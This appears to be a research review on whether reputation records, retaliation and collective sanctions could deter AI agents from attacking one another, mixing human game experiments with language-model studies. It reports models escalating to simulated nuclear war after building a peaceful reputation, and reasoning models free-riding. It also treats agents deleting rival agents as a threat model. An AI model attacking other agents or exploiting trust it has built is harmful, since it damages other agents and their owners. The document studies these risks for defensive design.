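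With reputation, agents collected more than 110 apples each on average, compared with about 50 without it, and spent less time out of play. The penalty for firing probably made play more peaceful, but the agents also had more apples and so less reason to fight over them, and the experiment can't separate these causes. When agents shared opinions with the whole population, they directed a larger proportion of their shots at agents in bad standing, but play was slightly less peaceful than when they shared opinions locally or not at all. Wu suggests that a bad reputation known to everyone exposed an agent to repeated attacks and gave it little chance to recover.

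### How far this applies to first strikes

Most of these games leave out fear as a motive. In the donation games of Zhu and colleagues and Lin and colleagues, the recipient can't harm the donor at the moment of choice, so refusing to help doesn't protect the donor. In the prisoner's dilemmas of Camera and Casari (2009), Duffy and Ochs, and Wu, the gain from defecting against a cooperator (g) equals the gain from defecting against a defector (l). A player's immediate incentive to defect is therefore the same however dangerous it thinks its partner is, and a record that lowered its estimate of the danger would not change it. For an agent facing a dangerous neighbour, l is typically far above g, and g may be negative.

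The harm also differs, because a recipient that gets no help can still play the next round, while an agent that loses its files or credentials may not be able to. In Zhu and colleagues' system, only the recipient reports what happened, so if an attacker deletes its victim, no message appears. Others might notice that the victim had gone silent, but they could not tell whether another agent had deleted it or its owner had shut it down.

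It is unclear whether the helping experiments overstate or understate how well records would deter first strikes. Six of Zhu and colleagues' eight models never helped anyone without gossip, so a record had a lot of room to increase helping. Language models may be more reluctant to destroy than to withhold help. Most of the models in Masumori and Ikegami's harshest test never attacked, so a record could have prevented few attacks. But GPT-5 went to war in nearly all of Chupilkin's baseline games.

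### An experiment with attacks and visible records

Harvest comes closest to the case of interest because its agents can attack and can see each other's reputations. But Wu fixed the rules of judgement in advance, rewarded agents for their reputations and made every removal temporary. Chupilkin's game would give a more direct test if victims survived and kept playing, agents changed partners every round, and the experimenter showed records to some agents and hid them from others.

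Twelve agents might play in random pairs, with a 90 per cent chance of another round. The prompt should state the payoffs in points and explain that they add up, because Chupilkin's prompt did not make this clear. Agents might not attack often even when records are hidden, since Camera and Casari's players cooperated more than half the time without seeing records. The experiment therefore needs its own hidden-record baseline for each model.

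To separate the two jobs of reputation, the experimenter could vary who sees what.

| Condition | The agent sees its partner's record | Later partners see the agent's record |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | No | No |
| Reading only | Yes | No |
| Recorded only | No | Yes |
| Open | Yes | Yes |

One game can test both middle conditions if it pairs each agent that only reads records with one that is only recorded. All agents should know the arrangement. Every record is blank in the first round, so reading one reveals nothing about the partner. If recorded agents attack less than unrecorded ones in that round, they are probably anticipating the consequences. This comparison would be informative because nearly all of Chupilkin's baseline wars began in the first round.

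The experimenter would also need two sets of payoffs. With g and l both at 0.5, the temptation to attack is the same whatever the partner does, and the prospect of being recorded should matter most. With g at −0.2 and l at 3, an agent has no reason to attack a partner it trusts, so reading a reassuring record should reduce attacks even if nobody punishes attackers. Duffy and Ochs asked some of their players to predict how many others would cooperate. Asking agents a similar question before each choice would show whether a record had changed their estimate of the danger or only their willingness to attack.

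A single added sentence sharply reduced GPT-4o's attacks in Masumori and Ikegami's test, so the word "record" might itself affect behaviour. As a control, experiments should tell some agents that a record exists but that no other agent will ever read it. If these agents attack as rarely as agents with visible records, fear of later consequences can't explain the restraint.

If half the agents attack in the first round when records are hidden, about 58 independent decisions per condition would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to one quarter when they are visible. The prompts or the random sampling would have to vary, because identical copies of a model may repeat the same answer. In later rounds, the agents' decisions affect one another, so each population of twelve should count as a single observation.

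A further version could let an attack remove its victim with probability 0.8. In one condition the host would record every attack, and in the other only a surviving victim could report it. Suppose a reported attack brings later losses worth 1.7, as in the earlier example. The attacker then expects to lose 1.7 if the host keeps the record, but only 0.34 if the record depends on the victim, which is less than the gain of 0.5 from attacking.

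## Reputations for restraint and reputations for retaliation

Most of the records discussed so far show whether an agent attacked or cheated a partner, but a record can also show how the agent responded to being attacked. An agent has a reputation for restraint if others believe it doesn't attack first, which reassures neighbours that might strike out of fear. It has a reputation for retaliation if they believe it hits back, which deters neighbours that might strike for gain. An agent can have either reputation without the other.

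An invented example shows why an agent may need a reputation for both restraint and retaliation. Suppose agent A is deciding whether to attack agent B, where g is 0.5 before any retaliation, l is 3, and retaliation would reduce A's payoff by 2. If A thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that B would retaliate, it expects to lose 1 from retaliation, so attacking a passive B would leave it 0.5 worse off. By the formula for the one-shot game, A then attacks only if it thinks there is more than about a 14 per cent chance that B will attack. If A thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that B would retaliate, its expected loss from retaliation is 0.2. Attacking a passive B then still gains A 0.3, so A attacks however unlikely it thinks B is to attack.

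| Chance that B attacks first | Chance that B retaliates | What A does |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | Attacks for gain |
| 2% | 50% | Holds back |
| 20% | 50% | Attacks out of fear |
| 20% | 10% | Attacks for gain and out of fear |

An agent is safe from another only if the other thinks it is both peaceful and likely to hit back if attacked. It is hard to earn both reputations, because an agent shows restraint by not fighting but usually has to fight to prove that it will retaliate. An agent that nobody has attacked has had no chance to retaliate, and may be tempted to attack someone just to look dangerous.

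### Earning a name for hitting back

*The value of vengefulness* (Benard, 2015) tested whether people give in to that temptation, using a hawk-dove game in which two players compete for a resource and both risk heavy losses if neither backs down. Participants became more aggressive when they could earn a reputation for reciprocating aggression, but not when they could earn one for initiating it. A reputation for reciprocating aggression also deterred partners more effectively than one for initiating it, and participants found it a more convincing sign of competitive ability. This may be because an aggressor can pick a weak victim, while a retaliator has to face whoever attacked it.

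So attacking first seems to be a poor way to look dangerous, at least among people. But the reputation that deterred best also made participants more aggressive, and it is unclear whether the deterrence outweighed the extra aggression. Szekely and Gambetta (2020), in *Does information about toughness decrease fighting?*, point out that Benard's participants faced only simulated partners with fixed strategies. The experiment therefore can't show how much people would have fought if both sides had responded to each other's reputations.

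In *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, Tingley and Walter (2011) had people play both defenders and entrants. A defender faced four or eight entrants, one after another. Each entrant could stay out or challenge, and the defender could fight a challenge or back down. An ordinary defender earned 300 points if the entrant stayed out, 160 for backing down and 70 for fighting. Fighting therefore earned the defender 90 points less than backing down in that round, while deterring a later entrant earned 140 more than backing down.

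One defender in three was committed, meaning its payoffs made fighting the better choice anyway. Entrants knew these odds but not which defenders were committed, so an ordinary defender could fight to look committed. Without this uncertainty, backward induction from the last entrant would rule out deterrence.

When there was only one entrant, ordinary defenders fought just 8 per cent of the time. They fought much more often when more entrants were still to come, so they seem to have fought mostly to build a reputation. Fighting also helped deter later entrants, who challenged significantly more often if they had seen the defender back down.

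But deterrence took time to develop. In the four-entrant game, more than 80 per cent of first entrants challenged, while the theory predicted about 36 per cent. Most first entrants also challenged in the eight-entrant game, where the theory predicted no challenges from the first three. Most ordinary defenders backed down against the first entrant, and they did so more often in the longer game, where a reputation was worth more. Some said afterwards that they had simply picked the option with the higher immediate payoff. Entrants became more cautious from around the third round, and defenders then went on fighting until the second-to-last entrant, when they had little left to protect.

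If AI agents behaved similarly, others would challenge a new agent most often before it had a record of fighting back. An agent that existed for only a few encounters might suffer losses building a reputation and never benefit from it.

### When others can match an agent's strength

Past aggression deters others only if they expect to do badly in a fight. In *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior?*, Benard, Berg and Mize let participants buy extra strength to see whether it made them less cautious. They ran two experiments, with 120 and 91 students. In each of 35 rounds, a participant and a partner competed for 50 points by challenging or deferring. If only one challenged, the challenger took all 50. If both deferred, they got 15 each. If both challenged, the winner got 50 and the loser lost 100.

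A participant could pay to raise its chance of winning such a fight from 50 to 75 per cent, if the partner hadn't done the same. The partners were again simulated, with some always challenging and others always deferring. The table gives the researchers' estimates of how often participants challenged each kind of partner.

| Price of extra strength | Partner had challenged last time | Partner had deferred last time |
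|---|---|---|
| 75 points | 46% | 58% |
| 25 points, first experiment | 70% | 73% |
| 25 points, second experiment | 55% | 60% |
| 10 points | 70% | 85% |

Benard and colleagues expected aggression to deter challenges when strength was expensive and to provoke retaliation when it was cheap. Aggression did deter challenges when strength cost 75 points. The effect disappeared at 25 points, where neither difference was statistically significant, but returned at 10. Further analysis suggested that it returned mainly because participants challenged deferential partners more often than they had at 25 points.

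The payoffs partly explain this. Challenging a partner that is sure to defer earns 50 points instead of 15. Against a partner that is sure to challenge, a participant who spends 25 points on an advantage loses 12.5 points on average, while one who defers loses nothing. Participants who spent that much to fight aggressive partners were therefore probably losing points, whether they acted out of anger or misjudged their chances. The experiment can't separate a reputation for retaliation from one for attacking first, because the aggressive partners challenged regardless of what the participant did.

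An agent may be able to show its strength without fighting. Szekely and Gambetta had participants hold a painful sitting position against a wall and graded them A, B or C on how long they lasted. Participants then played a game in which one player, with 3 units of money, could try to take a second player's 10. The second player could yield or resist. If the second player resisted, another wall sit would decide the fight, leaving the winner with 6 units and the loser with nothing.

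Players fought less when the potential attacker could see the other player's grade. A credible sign of strength lets a weaker player back off without a fight, though it does little to settle disputes between equals. The grades measured the ability to fight, not the willingness. For a software agent, a comparable display might be a public test in which it restores itself from a backup and blocks an attacker's access. This would show that the agent can defend itself without making it look more likely to attack.

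### Why a longer history can undo deterrence

Looking up a reputation takes time or money. In *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information*, Berger and De Silva (2021) asked whether deterrence can persist despite this. In their game, a challenger meets the owner of a resource worth v and either takes it or respects the owner's claim. If the challenger takes it, the owner yields or fights, and a fight leaves each with a net loss of c. With v and c both set to 1, the payoffs are as follows.

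| What happens | Challenger gets | Owner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger respects | 0 | 1 |
| Challenger takes, owner yields | 1 | 0 |
| Challenger takes, owner fights | −1 | −1 |

An owner that has lost its resource gains nothing immediate by fighting, so it would fight only to protect its reputation. If it fights with probability Q, a challenger that takes the resource can expect a payoff of (1 − Q) × v − Q × c. This is zero when Q equals v / (v + c), which here is one half. A challenger therefore does best to take from owners that fight less than half the time and leave alone those that fight more often.

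A challenger can find out whether the owner is tough or weak before deciding, but checking lowers its payoff by an amount a. Suppose a is 0.2 and each owner either always fights or always yields. If a share x of owners fight, a challenger that always takes gets 1 − 2x on average, one that always respects gets 0, and one that checks first and takes only from weak owners gets 0.8 − x. Checking is the best choice when between 20 and 80 per cent of owners fight. Below that range, taking from everyone is best, and above it, respecting everyone is best.

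Deterrence is therefore never evolutionarily stable, which would require any small group that behaves differently to do worse than the rest. If every owner is ready to fight, challengers that check lose 0.2 to learn something they could have assumed, so challengers that respect everyone replace them. Nobody then takes anything, so owners that would yield do just as well as owners that would fight. The number of yielders can drift upwards until challengers gain by taking. In the only stable state, every challenger takes and every owner yields.

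Even so, deterrence can emerge and last if challengers see only how an owner responded the last time someone took from it. Owners then do better by always fighting or always yielding than by mixing the two. An owner that has fought once keeps its tough reputation until someone next tries to take from it, and challengers that check leave it alone. If the population starts with enough variety, checking spreads and makes fighting worthwhile, so more owners fight. Once most owners fight, challengers shift from checking to respecting every owner. The population settles in a range of states where challengers respect owners and a large share of owners would fight. No single state in this range is stable, but after a small disturbance the population returns to the range. It is more likely to get there if checking is a small burden compared with fighting.

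A challenger that can see an owner's long history can estimate how often that owner fights. An owner that fights 51 per cent of the time then gets the same respect as one that always fights, while fighting about half as often. Owners converge on a rate near one half and become so alike that checking their histories is no longer worthwhile. Challengers stop checking and respect every owner, owners start to yield, and challengers that always take then spread. A stricter standard would help owners as a group, but no single challenger has a reason to apply one, because it already loses on average by taking from an owner that fights 60 per cent of the time.

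Berger and De Silva found the same pattern in simulations of 10,000 agents that made mistakes and copied successful neighbours. In one run, where challengers saw only the last action, about 70 per cent respected everyone and about 20 per cent checked first. In another, where challengers saw 35 past actions, deterrence broke down. As the number of visible actions rose, owners' average payoff fell gradually and then collapsed.

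This is consistent with the case for standing rules, which need more information to tell a first strike from a justified response. An owner in this game can't attack first, so nobody has to judge whether a fight was justified and nobody strikes out of fear. The game also depends on reputations taking effort to check. Earlier models in which deterrence evolved let challengers see reputations without effort, but they also assumed that each owner always fought or never did. Even if a host showed AI agents each other's records for free, reading them would use some of an agent's budget, though perhaps very little.

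### Groups that value different reputations

An attack can harm an agent's reputation with outsiders much more than within its own group. Otsubo and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Intergroup Aggressors*, studied how people judge a member of their own group who attacks another group. In the first of three experiments, Japanese adults read about a colleague who sued another company to delay its product development, or about a similar act by a teammate on a university soccer team. The two groups were competing in some versions and had no conflict in others. Participants rated the aggressor, and another colleague or teammate who did nothing, on a scale from 1 to 9. The table combines the published averages for the 838 people in the analysis.

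| Setting | Rating of the aggressor | Rating of the person who did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Company, competing groups | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Company, no conflict | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Soccer team, competing groups | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Soccer team, no conflict | 4.5 | 4.9 |

Competition improved the aggressor's reputation, but only to about the level of someone who had done nothing. This seems to be because people believed the aggressor meant to help the group. In the other two experiments, which used economic games, aggressors gained from a conflict between groups only if their attack benefited their own side. A group may therefore excuse an attack on a rival without rewarding it, and excusing it could be enough to weaken a sanction that depends on the attacker's own group.

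*Culture Clash* (Fouka and Schläpfer, 2022) models a deeper mismatch, between groups that keep different records. Pairs of players first decide whether to contribute to a joint project, and each can then give up some of its own payoff to punish the other. One group records whether its members contributed, and its members cooperate with partners that have good records and avoid the others. The second group records whether its members punished partners that failed to contribute, and its members contribute because they expect a partner with a tough reputation to punish them otherwise. Each system can sustain cooperation within its own group.

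Suppose a player gives up 1 unit to contribute, and the contribution produces 1.5 units, which the pair shares equally. The contributor gets back 0.75, for a net loss of 0.25. If the partner would punish a refusal by inflicting a loss of 0.5, contributing is better. If the partner never punishes, refusing is better unless it harms the player's own reputation.

When the two groups mix, a player from the punishment-based group always refuses to contribute, because its partners don't punish and its own group doesn't record whether it contributed. Players from the other group may still contribute for fear of punishment, but they avoid these encounters if they can. Sharing reputations across the groups doesn't solve the problem, because seeing that a partner has always cooperated gives a player from the punishment-based group no reason to cooperate in return. Two groups that use the same kind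 of record can cooperate with each other, as long as members' conduct towards outsiders affects their reputations in their own group.

The model predicts exploitation and avoidance, and Fouka and Schläpfer argue that such disputes can grow into open conflict. To test this, they compared how often revenge appears in the folklore of different ethnic groups. When the difference between a government's group and a rebel group was one standard deviation larger, the probability of conflict between them was 0.25 standard deviations higher. The result held after they accounted for several other cultural differences. But folklore about revenge is only a rough proxy for how a society uses reputation, and the correlation can't prove that incompatible reputations caused the fighting.

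These studies involved only people and mathematical models, so applying them to AI agents from different developers is an inference. One developer might judge its agents by whether they avoid harming others, and a second by whether they retaliate when attacked. Each developer's agents could keep the peace among themselves. When the two populations met, the second developer's agents might find that the others never retaliated and that raiding them didn't hurt their own reputations at home. Publishing every agent's record wouldn't stop this unless the second developer also counted attacks on outsiders against its agents.

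### A peaceful reputation in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, one language model earned a reputation for passivity that at first encouraged its opponents to press their advantage and later misled them. Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran 21 games in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in a crisis. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against a copy of itself. On each turn, both players announced their intentions and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action could differ from the announcement, and the options ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. The models could remember how their opponent had behaved, especially any major betrayals.

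In the nine games with no announced deadline, GPT-5.2 mostly promised restraint and kept its promises, and it lost all four of its games against the other two models. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) attributes these losses to opponents learning to trust its passivity and escalating beyond the point where it would follow. GPT-5.2 had more nuclear weapons than its opponents, but this didn't help because it had a reputation for restraint and none for retaliation, so they didn't expect it to use them.

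GPT-5.2 won six of the eight games with a deadline. In one of them, it played cautiously against Gemini for 18 turns. On the last of those turns, it threatened a sharp escalation but carried out only conventional operations. Gemini took this as part of a pattern of empty threats and predicted another conventional move. GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of nuclear strikes, which the simulation's random accident rule turned into full nuclear war. In another game, Claude was well ahead with one turn to go and thought GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won.

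Payne describes GPT-5.2 as exploiting its reputation but leaves open whether it did so on purpose. In the game against Gemini, it announced the same action it chose on the last turn, so it didn't send a false signal on that turn. In one deadline game, it explained that a limited response would leave it behind an opponent it expected to launch several strikes. That motive is closer to fear than to a long-planned betrayal. A deadline also removes the later turns when a reputation for restraint could be useful, so a model might drop its restraint near the end without having planned to.

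GPT-5.2 was already carrying out major military operations when it escalated, so these were not first strikes in the sense used here, but the same problem could arise with a first strike. A long peaceful record is weak evidence of what an agent will do when it has no future dealings to protect or when the stakes are much higher. For example, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at higher levels they went further than it had announced in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. A record would be more useful if it showed how much an agent stood to gain each time it held back.

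Games between copies of the same model also show why it matters what an agent is credible about. Two copies of Claude, which rated each other as highly credible, reached nuclear use on turn 4, and their game ended on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other as credible but played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Each result comes from a single game.

Payne's study can show that a model's reputation for passivity sometimes misleads its opponents, but it includes too few games to show how often. Payne quotes forecasts that fell short of what happened in four of GPT-5.2's eight deadline games. Even if these were the only such cases, and the games were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 16 to 84 per cent. The evidence that deadlines caused the change is limited. If they made no difference, GPT-5.2's results would still differ this much between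 the two sets of games about 6 per cent of the time. The games with deadlines also used different crisis scenarios, which may have affected its behaviour. Running the same scenario many times with and without a deadline would separate these explanations.

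## Collective sanctions and who pays for them

A reputation for retaliation protects only agents that can retaliate. An agent that has lost its credentials can't, and a weak one may not dare to, so others have to punish whoever attacks it. Game theorists call this community enforcement. Enforcers usually have to give something up to punish an attacker, and each of them benefits from the punishment even if others carry it out.

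### Forms of sanction

There are four main ways to punish an offending agent. Other agents can exclude it by refusing to trade or share a resource with it. They can fine it or keep a deposit that it paid on joining. The operator of a shared system can withdraw its permissions, such as the right to stop other agents' processes. Finally, other agents can counterattack by damaging the offender's files or shutting it down.

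In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) gave several of these options to 18 language-model traders. Each trader made one of three goods and had to barter for the other two. It could cheat by taking a partner's goods and delivering nothing. In separate versions of the market, traders could cut their link to a neighbour, pay to punish a cheat, file a complaint, or sign a contract requiring whoever failed to deliver to pay the other side 6 points.

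In this market, a unit costs 1 point to make and a unit of a needed good is worth 3, so a one-for-one exchange earns a trader 2 points. Each trader starts with at least three suppliers of each good it needs. A trader that punishes a cheat by dropping it loses nothing if another supplier can fill the gap, but loses 2 points a round for each unit it can't replace.

| Sanction | What it costs the punisher | Risk that others mistake it for a first strike |
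|---|---|---|
| Refusing to trade | Profit from dealing with the offender | Low, because any agent may decline a deal |
| Exclusion from a shared resource | The work of blocking access | Moderate, because the punishers gain the offender's share |
| Fine or forfeited deposit | Little, apart from judging the case | Low under rules fixed in advance, higher if the punishers keep the money |
| Loss of permissions | The operator's effort and the offender's useful work | Low from a neutral operator, high from a rival with administrator rights |
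| Counterattack | Resources, and the danger of retaliation | High, because an observer who missed the offence sees only the counterattack |

Counterattack is the riskiest choice on both counts. Refusing to trade poses the least risk to the record, but if an offender shares a server with its punishers, the operator may still have to block it.

### Why each agent prefers the others to act

Suppose an attack gains the attacker 10, the community detects it with probability 0.8, and each agent that joins the sanction imposes a loss of 2. If n agents take part, the attacker expects to lose 0.8 × 2 × n, or 1.6n. The community needs at least seven participants to deter the attack, because six bring the expected loss to only 9.6, while seven bring it to 11.2.

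Suppose a sanction needs seven agents to work, ten could take part, and each loses 1 unit of payoff by joining. The sanction can't undo the attack, so its only benefit is that it may deter the next one, if would-be attackers expect the same turnout next time. An agent's own contribution matters only if exactly six of the other nine join. With fewer than six, the sanction falls short anyway, and with seven or more, it works without the agent.

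| Chance that each of the others joins | Chance that exactly six of nine join | Value of deterrence that would justify paying 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 6.1 |
| 70% | 27% | 3.7 |
| 90% | 4.5% | 22 |

The last column shows how much an agent must value deterring the next attack before it does better by joining the sanction. An agent has less reason to join when the others are fairly reliable than when their turnout is in doubt. This is second-order free riding, in which an agent attacks no one but leaves the burden of punishing attackers to others.

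The problem is easier if the community names seven agents in advance. Each then knows that the sanction will fall short without it, so it has a reason to join whenever deterrence is worth more than 1 to it. This leaves little room for absences, though. If each of the seven takes part less than about 89 per cent of the time, the attacker's expected loss drops below 10.

Researchers often study free riding with a public goods game, in which members of a group pay into a common pool that grows in value, and all of them receive equal shares. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) adds punishers to this game. A punisher pays into the pool like any cooperator, and also pays γ to fine each defector in its group a larger amount, β. In a group with two defectors, a punisher therefore earns 2γ less than a cooperator that doesn't punish. In a group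 with no defectors, they earn the same, so nothing in these payoffs keeps the number of punishers up.

### Recording failures to punish

A community can make joining a sanction worthwhile by also sanctioning agents that don't join. An agent gains only 1 by staying out, so if the community notices 80 per cent of the time, the penalty has to exceed 1 / 0.8, or 1.25. Getting an agent to join is therefore much easier than deterring an attack, which takes a loss of more than 12.5 whenever the community detects it.

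Under a standing rule, failing to punish is an offence like any other. An agent that spares an offender loses its own good standing, and so does any agent that then spares that agent. This avoids the apparent need for a third group of agents to punish those that didn't punish the shirkers, and so on without end.

However, the rule needs more information than a list of attacks. The record must also show that the offender was in bad standing at the time, that the agent had been told so, and that the agent had a chance to act. If A and B would never have traded anyway, A's failure to trade with B does not show that A was sanctioning B. If one agent in five misses the report of an attack, a record that ignores this will wrongly mark a fifth of the honest agents. Secret sanctions don't work under this rule, because an agent has to prove that it took part, and the offender can then see whom to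 blame.

Deposits avoid most of these problems. If every agent hands over more than 12.5 on joining and loses it when the community detects an attack, the expected loss exceeds 10 and no one has to volunteer to punish the attacker. But someone must hold the money and decide the cases, and agents that can't afford the deposit can't join. The deposit also won't deter an attack that would gain more than 80 per cent of the deposit's value.

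### What people will pay to punish

Many people pay to punish others, even when a selfish player would leave it to someone else. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), a study of language models in hierarchies, cites Fehr and Gächter (2000) as showing that punishment by fellow players sustains cooperation. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, describes the version of the game that Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter used in 2008. Groups of four played ten rounds, with 20 tokens per player each round. Each token contributed to the pool returned 0.4 tokens to every member, so the contributor lost 0.6 while the group as a whole gained. Without punishment, people typically start by contributing about half their tokens, then give less and less. In the human data that Teo uses, the chance to punish raised final contributions by about 12 tokens.

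People also choose to live under such rules. In a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, players chose each round between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group whose members couldn't. In the final periods, 92.9 per cent chose the group with sanctions. Players contributed 18.3 of their 20 tokens on average and punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded.

In these games, the punisher belongs to the group that the free rider has harmed, but a bystander to an attack may have lost nothing. *Looking Under the Hood of Third-Party Punishment Reveals Design for Personal Benefit* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2016) examines why bystanders punish. In the first study, one person divided $10 with a recipient, and a third person could spend up to $5 to reduce what the divider kept. When the divider gave nothing, 55 per cent of the third parties spent at least $1,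 and 15 per cent spent all $5.

The researchers suspected that third parties punish because they expect the same treatment themselves. In a second study, with 395 people online, some punishers learned how the divider had treated both them and another person. Their own bad treatment affected punishment seven times as much as the other person's, and the smaller effect could be due to chance. Punishers who knew only how the divider had treated others did respond to that treatment. The greater weight people gave to their own treatment is a problem for community enforcement, because an attacker that consistently treats most of its neighbours well may face few punishers. But the offence in this study was a stingy division of money, and people might respond more strongly to an attack on someone else.

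*Exchange in the Absence of Legal Enforcement* (Hajikhameneh and Rubin, 2017) found in an experiment with 576 people that reporting an offence has costs too. Half were investors, who met a new partner each period. An investor could refuse to deal, which gave both players 10 francs, or send the money to the partner, who could then split 40 francs equally or keep them all. An investor who got nothing back could permanently mark the partner as bad, and every later investor saw the mark. No pair met twice, so only other investors benefited from a mark.

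In some sessions, marking a partner cost 5 francs. In some, an accident could also destroy the investor's 20 francs after the partner had shared honestly, and the investor couldn't tell this from cheating. The table shows how often investors who got nothing marked a partner with a clean record.

| Chance of an accident | Marking is free | Marking costs 5 francs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% |
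| 5% | 86% | 48% |
| 10% | 82% | 28% |
| 30% | 78% | 31% |

When marking was free and accidents were impossible, investors marked every cheat. When marking cost 5 francs, they marked only half, even though they knew for certain who had cheated. Doubt seems to have given them a further reason not to pay. When the chance of an accident was 10 per cent, investors who had to pay marked only 28 per cent of partners after a loss, although the published rates of sharing imply that cheating caused nearly nine in ten of those losses. Each percentage is based on 19 to 91 decisions, so small differences mean little.

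Hajikhameneh and Rubin point to trading networks that faced the same problem. Medieval Maghribi merchants had to write long letters to expose a dishonest agent, while members of the diamond trade's clubs could spread the news easily by fax. For software agents, sending a report should take almost no effort. The danger of revenge may deter them from reporting more than the effort does. Ng and Shen note that a trader who publicly warns others about a cheat helps the whole market but risks retaliation, because everyone can see who sent the warning.

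### Whether language models punish

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted the experiment of Gürerk and colleagues for groups of seven agents running on the same language model. In each of 15 rounds, an agent chose a group with or without sanctions and contributed up to 20 tokens to its pool. The pool grew by a factor of 1.6, and the group's members divided it equally. Members of the group with sanctions then received another 20 tokens to keep or spend on each other. Each token they spent could either reward another member with 1 token or punish that member by taking away 3.

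These payoffs recreate the participation problem. If all seven agents choose sanctions, one that contributes nothing gains about 15.4 tokens. The other six can take 18 tokens from it by spending one each. But if one of the six keeps its token, the free rider loses only 15 and still profits, unless another agent spends two.

| Player | Average contribution, of 20 | Rounds in the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Free riders |
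|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Gürerk and colleagues) | 18.3 | 92.9%, final periods | 1.66 | near 0%, final periods |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 7.2% |
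| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 69.3% |

The last five rows are OpenAI models that reason at length before answering, and they contributed less than the other four. In their explanations, they often worked out that contributing nothing gave the highest payoff. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't by itself lead to more cooperation. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the ranking may not hold for current ones. The results for o1-preview and the high setting of o3-mini also come from only one run each.

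Every model rewarded more often than it punished. For the models in the upper rows, this could be because they had no free riders to punish, but o1-mini had many and still gave more rewards. A reward also only moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment destroys four tokens in total.

Preventing attacks with rewards would take a lot of resources, though. In the earlier illustration, the community would have to give every agent more than 12.5 each time that agent passed up a chance to attack, whereas penalties apply only to agents that attack.

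Choosing the group with sanctions didn't guarantee high contributions. o3-mini at its medium setting always chose that group but contributed only slightly more than half of its tokens, while GPT-4o-mini chose it much less often and contributed more. o1-mini agents mostly stayed in the other group, where they couldn't be punished. An AI agent that plans to attack could likewise stay out of a deposit scheme, unless the operator of the shared system requires agents to join before using it.

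Later studies also give little evidence that language models will volunteer to punish. Teo ran the four-player game with Qwen 2.5, a family of fairly small open models, and found that a punishment stage didn't raise their final contributions. The models didn't retaliate after punishment either. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed what rules their society should have. In 30 runs across three environments, they never proposed that an agent should pay to punish another. They did propose penalties, but only ones that an overseer or the simulation would impose. A rival method that evolved the rules by selection did produce a peer punishment rule.

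The agents' preference for an overseer may be sensible. Ng and Shen compared eight versions of their market while adding more traders programmed to cheat. The versions included paid sanctions, cutting links and a complaints procedure, but the one that held up best used a neutral mediator, which can complete both sides of a trade or cancel it. Ng and Shen then used language models to attack the mediated market, and the most damaging attack lowered honest traders' earnings by 13.3 per cent without causing a collapse. A mediator prevents cheating, so nobody has to volunteer to punish it. The closest equivalent for first strikes would be a host that blocks one agent from stopping another's processes without approval.

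Exclusion may also work better than punishment that reduces the punisher's own payoff. Ng and Shen cite a 2025 system by Fu and colleagues that let language models cut their links to defectors. Cooperation in a public goods game rose from 0.19 to 0.85, but the system also tracked reputations, so cutting links can't account for all of the increase.

### Graduated sanctions

Any sanction will sometimes hit an innocent agent, and a more severe sanction does that agent more harm. Elinor Ostrom studied how communities manage shared resources and found that the communities that last tend to match penalties to the seriousness and context of an offence. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) shows how penalties that rise with repeated offences can change a prisoner's dilemma.

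Harré states the payoffs as years in jail. If both players cooperate, each gets 1 year, and if both defect, each gets 2. If only one defects, the defector gets none and the cooperator gets 3. Defecting therefore saves a player 1 year whatever the other does. Subtracting each player's years from 2 gives the payoffs of the attack game used here, with g and l both equal to 1.

Each player also has a counter, k, of its past defections. A player that defects gets an extra λk years, where λ sets the rule's severity. Once λk exceeds 1, cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does. The table below shows the case where λ is 0.4.

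| Past attacks (k) | Extra penalty for the next attack | Net gain from the next attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 | −0.2 |

The rule is lenient towards mistakes, because an agent that attacks once through a software fault receives no extra penalty. Harré suggests that the counter could also fade over time, so that old lapses wouldn't count for ever. But a deliberate attacker benefits from the same leniency. With λ at 0.4, it can make three profitable attacks before the rule deters it, and even a very high λ adds no penalty to the first attack.

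Harré expects agents that plan ahead to avoid offending even while penalties are light. That doesn't follow from these payoffs alone, because the counter increases penalties only for later attacks and imposes none on a peaceful agent. An agent that plans ahead would do better to save its free attack for the most valuable target. If that attack deletes the victim, a heavier penalty for the second offence comes too late to help. A community could instead base penalties on both the damage and the number of offences, with a warning for blocking a process and the full penalty for deleting an agent.

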